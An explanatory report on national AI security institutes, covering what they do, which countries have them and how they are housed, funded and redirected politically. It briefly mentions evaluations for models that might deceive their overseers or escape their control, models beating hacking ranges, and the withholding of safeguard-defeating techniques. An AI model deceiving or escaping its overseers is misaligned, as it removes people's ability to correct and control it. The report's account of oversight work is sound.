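# Dedicated AI security institutions: what they do, which countries have them, and what states without one lack

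## What a dedicated AI security institution is

An AI security institution is a public body whose main task is to give a government technical knowledge of the risks of advanced AI. Most are called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes, and this report uses "institute" for all of them. Their researchers test AI models, track what developers are building, and brief ministers and officials on what they find. The first was Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has more than 100 technical staff and describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement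 and standards agency of the Department of Commerce.

Institutes concern themselves mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GO-Science (2023), the British government's science office, defined the category by what "today's most advanced models" can do, so it changes as models improve, and a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it. Many frontier models run only on their developer's servers, where the company can block a user or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, and nobody can withdraw access afterwards. In the AI Security Institute's tests of hacking skills, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A government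 that sees a dangerous skill appear in a closed model therefore has perhaps half a year before people it cannot trace have the same skill through an open one.

### One task, five bodies

When a developer releases a new model, a government may want to know whether it helps attackers break into computers. Finding out is routine work for an AI security institute, which runs an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The British institute, for example, built a series of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult of them.

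The institute's job largely ends once it has produced and explained an evaluation result. In the founding policy paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British government wrote that the new body was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It hoped that evaluations would provide early warning and help governments and companies make better decisions.

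A regulator such as the EU's AI Office can compel developers to act. Under the EU AI Act, which it enforces, the office can demand documents from developers and fine those that break the rules. It could also require the developer of a model that helps attackers to reduce the risk. The British institute can only publish, advise and persuade, and it needs the developer's cooperation even to test a model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies this dependence as the weak point of the British arrangement, because companies have voluntarily let the institute test some models before release but can stop at any time.

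A computer security incident response team (CSIRT, in some countries CIRT or CERT) is the national or sectoral team that handles cyberattacks. It knows which systems on a network are exposed, who is attacking them and how to get an intruder out, but it would not normally test the model. In Britain the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does this work at national level, among other duties, and in the example it acted after the institute. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), posted on 1 December, the NCSC called the range result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. The institute had measured a skill under test conditions, and turning that result into advice for a hospital's IT department took people who knew which systems hospitals leave exposed.

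An AI ministry, or a strategy office in a prime minister's department, studies whether schools, firms and tax offices could use a model and what would speed that up. A state can have an active AI strategy office and still have nobody who could tell whether a given model can write a working exploit. Britain had one team responsible for both safety and adoption for a few months, then split the work. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that safety research and evaluation went to the new institute, while finding public-sector uses for AI and building up the country's AI capabilities stayed with the ministry as policy work.

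Private evaluators are the organisations most similar to these institutions. They do much the same tests, often with people who have moved between the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes together probably have only a few hundred full-time staff dedicated to safety evaluation. A private evaluator could run the hacking test as well as an institute could, but it answers to its board, funders or client, and ministers cannot count on it to exist next year. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on questions of national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. This argument is most convincing for biological and nuclear weapons. It is less convincing for hacking, where much of the expertise is in private firms; the British team's own early partners included Trail of Bits, a security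 consultancy.

### Two meanings of "AI security"

People use "AI security" to mean two things. One is protecting AI systems from attack, such as the theft of a model's parameters or the deliberate corruption of its training data. The other is protecting a country from harm done with AI or by it. The UK Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published jointly with the AI Security Institute and the NCSC, uses the term in the second sense. Institutes do both kinds of work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guidelines for making AI systems more secure, and also evaluations of what models could contribute to cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

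"AI safety" overlaps with both. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose to separate the terms by intent. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its resilience against deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Their example is a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes the checksum, and if the numbers differ, he knows something went wrong. A checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Accidental and deliberate changes therefore need very different defences, even when the damage to the message is the same.

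The distinction between safety and security blurs in practice. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car has breached its security, and the crash that follows is a safety failure. Institutes also spend much of their time on a case that fits neither definition well. If a criminal uses an open-weight model without safeguards to write an exploit, nobody has attacked the model, and the harm is intended. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific survey that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit, avoids the problem by using "safety" broadly enough to include malicious use.

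The first institutes also covered both safety and security. Britain's technology department, DSIT, put both in its institute's scope from the start, and the Bletchley Declaration listed "potential intentional misuse" beside failures of control among the *safety* risks of frontier AI. An institute's name is therefore a poor guide to its work. Britain's institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025 and continued to test for cyber misuse.

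### From a taskforce to a network, 2023–2024

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. It was modelled on the Covid-era Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth, an investor, was to lead it and report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) recorded that the technology department (DSIT) employed roughly 1,500 civil servants that June but only one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of combined frontier AI experience, though this is a crude measure of a state's competence, as Hogarth partly conceded.

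The same report argued that such a team was needed because models that write better software may make cyberattacks easier, and models that understand biology may do the same for biological weapons. If no neutral party tests for these risks, it argued, the companies are "marking their own homework". In September the government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute's stated mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

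At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, and its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". Japan followed with its own institute in February 2024. By then the British AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before their release.

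At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of such bodies. At the time, several of these members had little more than a plan for an institute or an existing office they could put forward as one. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (hereafter "international network").

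### What the first institutes had in common

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examined seven jurisdictions and identified the institutes of three, the UK, the US and Japan, as a "first wave" with a common design. All three institutes were government bodies with technical experts at their core. They were responsible for the safety of advanced AI but not for AI policy at large, and none had regulatory powers. Their work consisted of research, standards and cooperation, all of which involved evaluations. Research improved the tests, the tests informed standards, and cooperation often meant sharing methods or results.

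Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of legal powers was mostly an advantage. An institute that cannot fine anyone stays small, avoids much of the politics, and gets companies to cooperate more easily. Being part of government probably also helped with access, since companies that refused might prompt legislation. But they acknowledged that a single agency with both the experts and the legal powers might write sounder rules.

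The EU AI Office is hard to classify. It evaluates models, has an AI safety unit and represents the EU in the network, but it also regulates an entire market. Araujo and colleagues describe it as "contemporaneous" with the first wave but distinct from it. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* goes further, with a section headed "The EU AI Office is not an AI Safety Institute". It notes that more than 100 days after launch the office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a chief scientist, whereas the British taskforce had recruited several well-known researchers in under three months. Slow hiring in the first summer is weak evidence of what kind of body the office is. The definition is a better test. The office's main task is to enforce a law, which makes it a regulator that also performs an institute's functions.

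The 2024 study describes the institutes at one point in time and relies largely on government announcements. Of the three first-wave institutes, only the British one had published substantial evaluation work. The American institute had detailed plans and around a dozen staff, and the Japanese one had said it would do no research and development of its own. The study could therefore identify common features in the institutes' design, but not show that the design worked. Some critics it cites argued that testing a model in isolation reveals too little about what happens once people use it, and that companies can game the tests. Others worried that an institute that depends on companies for access would be too lenient with them. Araujo and colleagues added their own concern that if every new institute runs the same general tests on the same few models, each one adds less than the last. They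 also noted that every institute so far belonged to a high-income country.

A mandate for safety alone was one of the common features, but the American body's remit is now broader. It includes assessing the state of international competition in AI and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

### The functions of an institute

Five functions matter for judging what an institute gives a state. The first is *access* to models, ideally pre-deployment access, which lets the institute test a model before its developer releases it. The second is *testing*, which means evaluations like the one on the cyber range. DSIT's original list of evaluations also covered biological and chemical misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and signs that a model might deceive the people in charge of it or escape their control.

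*Threat monitoring* means continuously collecting and interpreting signs that AI is causing harm, or soon could, through misuse or its own misbehavior. Each test measures a single model once, so monitoring combines many test results with other evidence, as the British institute did when it tracked how closely open-weight models follow closed ones.

Institutes can also *help with incidents*. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Incident response includes detection, reporting, analysis, containment, recovery and learning from what happened. Institutes rarely run the response, but they can explain what a model can do and write guidance beforehand. For example, NIST has announced key practices from CAISSI on incident readiness for those who train and evaluate advanced systems.

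The last function is *international exchange*. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes jointly assessed a Chinese model. Part of the assessment, as in the example task, was to give the model a known software flaw and measure how often it could build a complete working attack.

All of this takes technical staff, computing power and money. A lower-capacity state is one that has little of each for overseeing AI. The term does not refer to any region, and a small rich country may qualify. Such a state ultimately needs resilience, the ability to foresee, absorb and recover from harm caused with or by AI. It may already have a CSIRT that is good at recovering from cyberattacks. Foresight is harder to achieve because it requires someone to have tested the model.

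## Which countries have one

Very few governments employ people who test frontier models. As of 5 December 2026, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada have an institute that meets a strict definition. France, Germany, Australia and India have created an institute or started to, but each either fails some condition of the definition or has yet to show that it meets it. The European Union and China have organisations that do some of the same work under a different kind of mandate.

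### The rule and the count

Under the strict definition, a body must meet three conditions. It must have a public mandate, meaning that a government has made technical knowledge of advanced AI's risks the body's main task. It must have its own technical staff, either hired directly or posted from another agency. It must also have published test results, methods or guidance under its own name. The mandate condition excludes university laboratories and private evaluators. The other two exclude institutes that exist mostly as announcements, since governments tend to announce an institute well before it can test anything. Canada's institute, for example, opened seven months after the government promised it.

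| Country | Body | Year | Host ministry or agency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Operating |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Operating |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Operating |
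| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Operating |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Operating |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Operating |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Operating through partner bodies |
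| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Operating, newly established |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Operating through partner bodies |
| Germany | AISI Deutschland (DE-AISI) | 2026 | Federal Office for Information Security and Federal Network Agency | Being built |
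| European Union | AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Operating, mainly as a regulator |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | None; a group of universities, laboratories and think tanks | Operating as a network |
| Kenya | No dedicated body | – | – | Member of the international network only |

The total changes a good deal depending on which conditions apply. Without the requirement for published work, Australia also qualifies, making seven. Without the requirement for its own staff, France qualifies instead of Australia, again making seven, and India would make eight if papers by its partner universities count as the institute's own. If a mandate alone is enough, Australia, France, India and Germany all qualify, and the total is ten. Dropping only the mandate would let in the EU AI Office and China's state-backed laboratories, but also every country with a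 good university research group, so the total would no longer be a count of government institutes.

### How much the institutes publish

Britain is the easiest country to classify. Its AI Security Institute has published reports on hacking skills and a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. The only doubt is which ministry oversees it. The government issued *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech the AI minister gave in October, under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. But when the institute's two directors posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 30 November, the website that carried it still placed the institute in the science department. The table follows the institute's own description.

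The American centre, CAISSI, is harder to classify. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on the safety of particular systems no longer appeared. But guidance still comes out. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Three of the centre's 2026 assessments also remain public, all of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3). On that record CAISSI meets the condition, but it would fail a stricter version that required recent public tests of American models, which include the most capable ones.

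The US institute has also changed its name twice, so anyone counting institutions from older and newer lists may count it more than once. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In October 2026 CAISI became CAISSI.

Singapore and Canada have both published work on evaluation methods this year. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a paper from each, along with one from France. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system as people use it, whereas most evaluations test only the underlying model. The Canadian paper argues that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about their purpose and methods, but hold back material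 such as test questions on biological weapons or working techniques for defeating safeguards. The French paper covers what to test first when time, computing power and expertise are short. Such work helps other evaluators, but a minister couldn't use it to learn what a newly released model can do. If countries had to publish results on named models to be counted, more of the list would be in doubt.

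Japan's institute had about 23 people in 2024 and has published guides to evaluation and to red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. South Korea's institute has tested AI agents jointly with Singapore's. Japan's and South Korea's institutes both qualify as dedicated AI security institutions, though there is less public evidence of their work than of Britain's.

Australia is probably the seventh country with a dedicated institute. The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025, gave it four years of funding and appointed a general manager. Australia also already belongs to the international network. The strict count excludes the institute only because its own published output after one year is still uncertain.

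### France, India and Germany: staff on loan

The French government created INESIA in January 2025 without setting up a new legal entity. Researchers at four existing organisations do the work: the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. France can still reasonably be counted, because INESIA has a public mandate, publishes under its own name, and draws on expertise that a new institute would need years to recruit. However, its researchers have other employers with other priorities, so INESIA has less freedom to reassign them at short notice when a worrying model is released. Whether to count France depends on whether the reader gives more weight to its capacity to test models or to INESIA's authority to order tests quickly.

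India spreads the work even more widely. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025 as a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for building up AI in the country, and the spokes are universities, technology institutes and companies that carry out the projects. The institute's brief is to promote research that draws on Indian datasets and reflects the country's social and linguistic diversity. This research is useful, because a model that works safely in English may well fail in Marathi, and few foreign institutes will do it for India. But it is also a reason to doubt that the institute counts as a security institution, since it is very different from testing whether a frontier model can help somebody build a weapon. The table therefore lists India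 as having a mandated body with no technical team of its own that is known to do such testing.

Germany's institute is the newest. The National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create it. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes what exists so far as a virtual institution around a "nucleus" that draws on existing capacity at two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security handles cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly, according to Invest in Berlin, the city's business promotion site. A digital ministry spokesperson reportedly called the nucleus operational in early August. The institute formally opened on 31 August, without a photo call or ceremony, according to the news agency report *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

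So Germany has an institute in the sense that people in two agencies now do the work under a common name. The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, but the government has promised a second phase with more subjects and more capacity. The location is also provisional. Three days after the opening in Berlin, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) described Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken as competing to host it. "Being built" is the fairest label, and the strict count could include Germany within a year or two.

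### The EU AI Office and China

The EU AI Office has technical staff and publishes guidance, so only its mandate as a regulator keeps it off the strict list. It should be included in a count of organisations able to evaluate a frontier model, but not in a count of countries, since the EU is not a country. The office matters most for the 25 EU members other than France and Germany, because most of them have nothing closer to an institute. How much of its technical knowledge reaches their national ministries is unclear.

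China's arrangement fits the definition least well. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association serves as a contact for foreign governments, and its members do the testing. The Shanghai laboratory, for example, published evaluations in 2025 covering hacking, biological and chemical misuse, and deception by models.

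The Chinese association is arguably the French model on a larger scale. The difference is that the French state created INESIA and told it what to do, whereas researchers and institutions started the Chinese association, with official support but without a comparable public mandate. That distinction is thin, because the Chinese state backs most of the association's members. China's absence from the strict list of ten therefore reflects how it has organised the work, and it probably has more capacity to test frontier models than several of the countries on the list.

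### Why network membership is a poor test

The international network had ten members when its representatives met in Seoul in July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All six countries on the strict list are members. Of the other four members, two have institutes that do not or may not meet the list's criteria, one is represented by a regulator, and one has no institute.

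Germany has an institute and India has a mandated body, but neither country is a member of the network. Germany and Italy were among the countries that agreed to form it in May 2024, and Italy is not a member now either. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504300001*, complained that Germany was outside the network "contrary to original plans" and took part at most indirectly, through the EU AI Office, whose own place there was awkward because it is a regulator. Germany opened its institute after that submission, and Pralle and colleagues read its joint statements with Britain and France as a sign that it intends to join.

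A government can join a network without having an institute. Joining takes only an agreement to take part and an official to send to the meetings, while an institute needs a budget, a host agency and people who can run tests. The 2024 statement behind the network initially required little of its signatories. They promised only to support the development of institutes, whose work the statement described as research, testing "and/or" guidance. Germany took two years after that promise to reach a decision on an institute.

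Kenya causes the most confusion because it is the network's only African member but joined without announcing the details of an institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that African countries had computer incident response teams but that none hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. The paper appeared after Kenya had joined the network, and one co-author works at Qhala, a technology company in Nairobi, so the researchers are unlikely to have overlooked a Kenyan institute.

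Wählisch nevertheless includes Kenya in a list of places that have established one. The list consists of the network's ten members plus India, which suggests that Wählisch took membership as proof of having an institute. The mistake is easy to make because the group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members changed the name, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute still writes that the network "brings together Institutes globally" and names Kenya among their locations. Segun and colleagues looked at the continent directly, so their finding deserves more weight, but it dates from 2025. Evidence of a Kenyan body with a name, a host and a staff would settle the question.

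### Where there are none

All six countries on the strict list are high-income economies in North America, Europe or East and Southeast Asia. Together they have about 630 million people, roughly 8 per cent of the world's population. The broader list of ten covers a little over a quarter of the world's population, nearly two-thirds of it in India. India is also the only one of the ten that is not high-income, which makes it the first exception to the pattern that Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024.

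No low-income country has an institute, and present evidence suggests that no country in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East or Central Asia has one either. Singapore has the only one in Southeast Asia. If the list of ten is complete, 183 of the 193 UN member states have no body with such a mandate, and 187 have none that meets the strict definition.

The evidence for these figures is stronger for some regions than for others. Researchers who looked for such institutes in Africa reported finding none. They also looked at broader activity, and only 26.8 per cent of the African states for which they had measurements showed any concrete work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. For Latin America and the Middle East, there is mostly no evidence either way. Brazil and Israel are the countries in those regions most likely to have an institution that the count missed,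 since both have sizeable technology sectors and established cybersecurity agencies. Neither belongs to the international network or appears on Wählisch's list, which is broad enough to include Kenya. A cybersecurity agency or an AI strategy office would not meet the definition. Both countries stay out of the count for now, though these sources could be missing a body that either government set up recently.

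Wealth does not guarantee an institute either. Italy endorsed the idea in Seoul but appears on neither list, and the same is true of most other rich European countries. Those in the EU can at least rely on the AI Office, while countries such as Zambia and Bolivia have no equivalent supranational body.

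## Legal form, powers, money and political control

Every government that set up an institute had to decide where in government to put it, whether it could compel developers to do anything, how to fund and staff it, and who could change its instructions. Britain and the United States built research teams inside existing departments. The EU gave its experts regulatory powers, and Germany opened an institute before choosing a permanent legal form for it.

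| Body | Where it sits | Power over developers | Staffing | Who can redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | None | More than 100 technical staff | The prime minister |
| US CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | None | About a dozen in 2024 | The commerce secretary and the White House |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information, require changes and impose fines | About 140 planned in 2024 | The Commission, within the AI Act |
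| Germany's DE-AISI | Two federal agencies, for now | None | Staff of those agencies | The federal government |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | About 23 in 2024 | Several ministries together |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None | Part of a large public research institute | The science minister, within the AI Basic Act |

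### Which department runs the British institute

The British institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The institute's website still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham broke up when he became prime minister in July 2026. According to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. Civil Service World reported the same transfer in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*.

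The AI minister's role adds to the confusion. Kanishka Narayan works across the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, so his announcements can carry both names. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which houses Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office, and some descriptions put the institute there. The government put a new AI Taskforce in that office, but it named only the Cabinet Office as the institute's home.

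The move brought the institute closer to both the prime minister and the people whose job is to spread AI. The new taskforce runs the government's whole AI strategy, including growth and public service reform. Ollie Ilott, who used to run the institute, heads the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer until the end of September. She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

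Ministers separated safety research from promoting AI adoption in 2023, but one department is now responsible for both again. Worrying test results can therefore quickly reach somebody who can act on them. But the ministers who want hospitals and tax offices to adopt AI quickly also control the institute's budget and senior appointments. There is no public sign so far that this has softened its findings, and in November its directors sent Burnham a blunt warning. Still, no statute protects the institute, so Burnham could move it without an act of Parliament, and a successor could move it again.

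### Money and staff

Britain launched the original taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and has since pledged £360 million. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for the institute in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years, so this is roughly £80 million a year if ministers spread it evenly. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

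The October money was part of a larger package. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented protection from threats alongside measures to help British AI firms and spread AI's benefits around the country. The package also included £100 million for a separate national AI Biosecurity Lab, almost as much as the institute's own increase, so ministers evidently don't intend the institute to do all of the state's technical work on AI threats.

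Of the first two institutes, the American one started with much less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 budget, though that figure is a poor guide to the centre's size today.

Salaries are a particular difficulty because a government competes for staff with the companies it wants to test, and ordinary civil service pay cannot match what those companies offer. Institutes can offer interesting problems, early access to models and a public purpose, but they also need enough freedom over pay that a researcher can afford to accept. A large budget helps with this only if the host department's rules let the institute spend it on staff.

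### The American centre and the renamings

NIST was a sensible home for the American institute in 2023 because it already employed measurement scientists and companies were used to adopting its technical standards voluntarily. But NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose job is to help American business, and President Biden's administration had created the institute without legislation. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on returning to office in January 2025, and that June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed the institute's name and instructions in a single statement.

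Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, but wanted the centre to concentrate on risks it could demonstrate. He also told it to compare American systems with foreign rivals' systems, and to look for back doors and covert foreign influence in the rivals' models. This probably helps explain why the centre's three public assessments from 2026 all cover Chinese models.

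Wählisch takes the episode as a warning to Germany that a new administration can change an institute's research, its relations with companies and the risks it prioritises. Later events support that reading. According to the Associated Press, the centre's staff now report to the White House. If so, NIST has probably lost much of its say over the centre's work, though it remains the centre's formal home.

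Britain renamed its institute four months before the Americans did. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. That left unclear whether it would still study AI systems that escape human control. In a letter to Parliament about the institute, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that ministers had to consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals who misuse them.

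The British institute also continued to study AI's wider effects on society. In December 2025, ten months after the renaming, it reported that nearly 10 per cent of people in Britain used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week. The British renaming seems to have changed the institute's emphasis and how ministers described it to the public. The American renaming went further, because it gave the centre a role in economic competition that its founders had not planned.

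### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission and has no separate legal existence. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models. If a developer's documents leave questions unanswered, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns about a large-scale risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

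Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can also send the office a formal alert about a particular model, which can lead to an evaluation. British researchers who find something equally alarming can tell ministers and the company, but doing so does not trigger a formal procedure.

Enforcement affects the kind of staff the office needs. At the launch in 2024 the Commission planned for about 140 people, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers. Anything the office learns may become evidence, so a developer's lawyers have good reason to hand over little more than the law requires. The office must also give the company a chance to reply before it imposes a penalty, which takes time.

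In return, the office has the most secure mandate of the bodies compared here. The Commission can reorganise it, leave it short of staff or choose to treat a developer leniently. But removing its legal duties would require the European Parliament and the member states' governments to amend the Act, a barrier Lutnick did not face.

### Germany's unfinished design

Germany could learn from all these examples when it planned DE-AISI. Wählisch writes that the issue had gained wider attention there during a public debate over whether attackers might use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model against the financial system. The government was able to formally announce DE-AISI on 31 August 2026, only twelve weeks after the National Security Council's decision of 8 June, because it began with a "nucleus" of existing staff from the cybersecurity agency BSI and the network regulator BNetzA.

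DE-AISI's mandate is purely non-regulatory. It is to provide scientific and technical expertise and help the government judge strategic risks, while the EU AI Office and Germany's market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act. Pralle and colleagues find the German debate moving towards agreement on this point. Under the proposals they reviewed, the institute would write regular situation assessments for all ministries, test frontier models, do the research those tests require, contribute to technical standards and work with partner institutes abroad.

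Interest groups want DE-AISI clearly separate from regulators such as BSI and BNetzA, because they expect developers to cooperate more readily with people who cannot punish them. But the institute's nucleus draws on both agencies, so a developer who meets the German testers today may be talking to a regulator's employees, even though the institute itself cannot penalise anyone. The government can defend this arrangement as temporary, but the longer it lasts, the harder it will be to persuade companies that the institute is separate from the regulators.

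The proposals differ more on scope. Many would go beyond cybersecurity to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to the loss of human control over AI systems. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, wants a narrow research body that studies what frontier models could do to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, want a broader one that would also study ethical questions, data privacy and how well people can supervise AI systems, as well as what employers, hospitals, public authorities and the police do with AI.

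The government has leaned towards a broad remit. It wants the institute to assess the opportunities of advanced models as well as the risks, and to pass security findings on to business and civil society. The DFKI researchers have a point, since far more Germans will deal with AI at a job centre or a hospital than will ever face an AI-assisted weapon. But Bitkom's narrower version is a safer start for a team that still works with other agencies' staff. Testing recruitment software takes different specialists from testing a model's knowledge of pathogens, and Germany already has authorities responsible for employment and data protection. Assessing opportunities also carries a risk, because ministries that want good news about AI will be tempted to get it from the institute.

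The government has also not settled the institute's permanent legal form. Pralle and colleagues propose a limited liability company (GmbH) owned by the federal government, an idea they link to pay and flexibility. German public agencies pay by fixed scales and follow slow rules for hiring and purchasing, whereas a company can write its own contracts. Incorporation alone might not be enough, because federal budget rules generally forbid organisations that depend on federal grants from paying their employees better than the government pays its own. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, has been a GmbH since 2019, but parliament still had to pass a special law in 2023 to exempt it from this rule.

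A GmbH would be a good answer to the pay problem, but it would be less independent of the government than it sounds. Under German company law, the owner can give the managing directors binding instructions, and the owner here would be the federal government. If Germany wants an institute that can publish findings its ministers dislike, it will have to write that freedom into the company's articles or a statute. Parliament can also see less of what happens inside a company than inside a federal agency, which is a drawback for a body that will handle secret material.

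### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea both put their institutes inside existing technical organisations rather than directly under ministers. Japan chose the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry that also runs national computing exams and gives cybersecurity advice. Several ministries jointly steer the institute, so no single minister can easily change its direction. However, needing agreement from many ministries makes it hard to move quickly into a disputed area.

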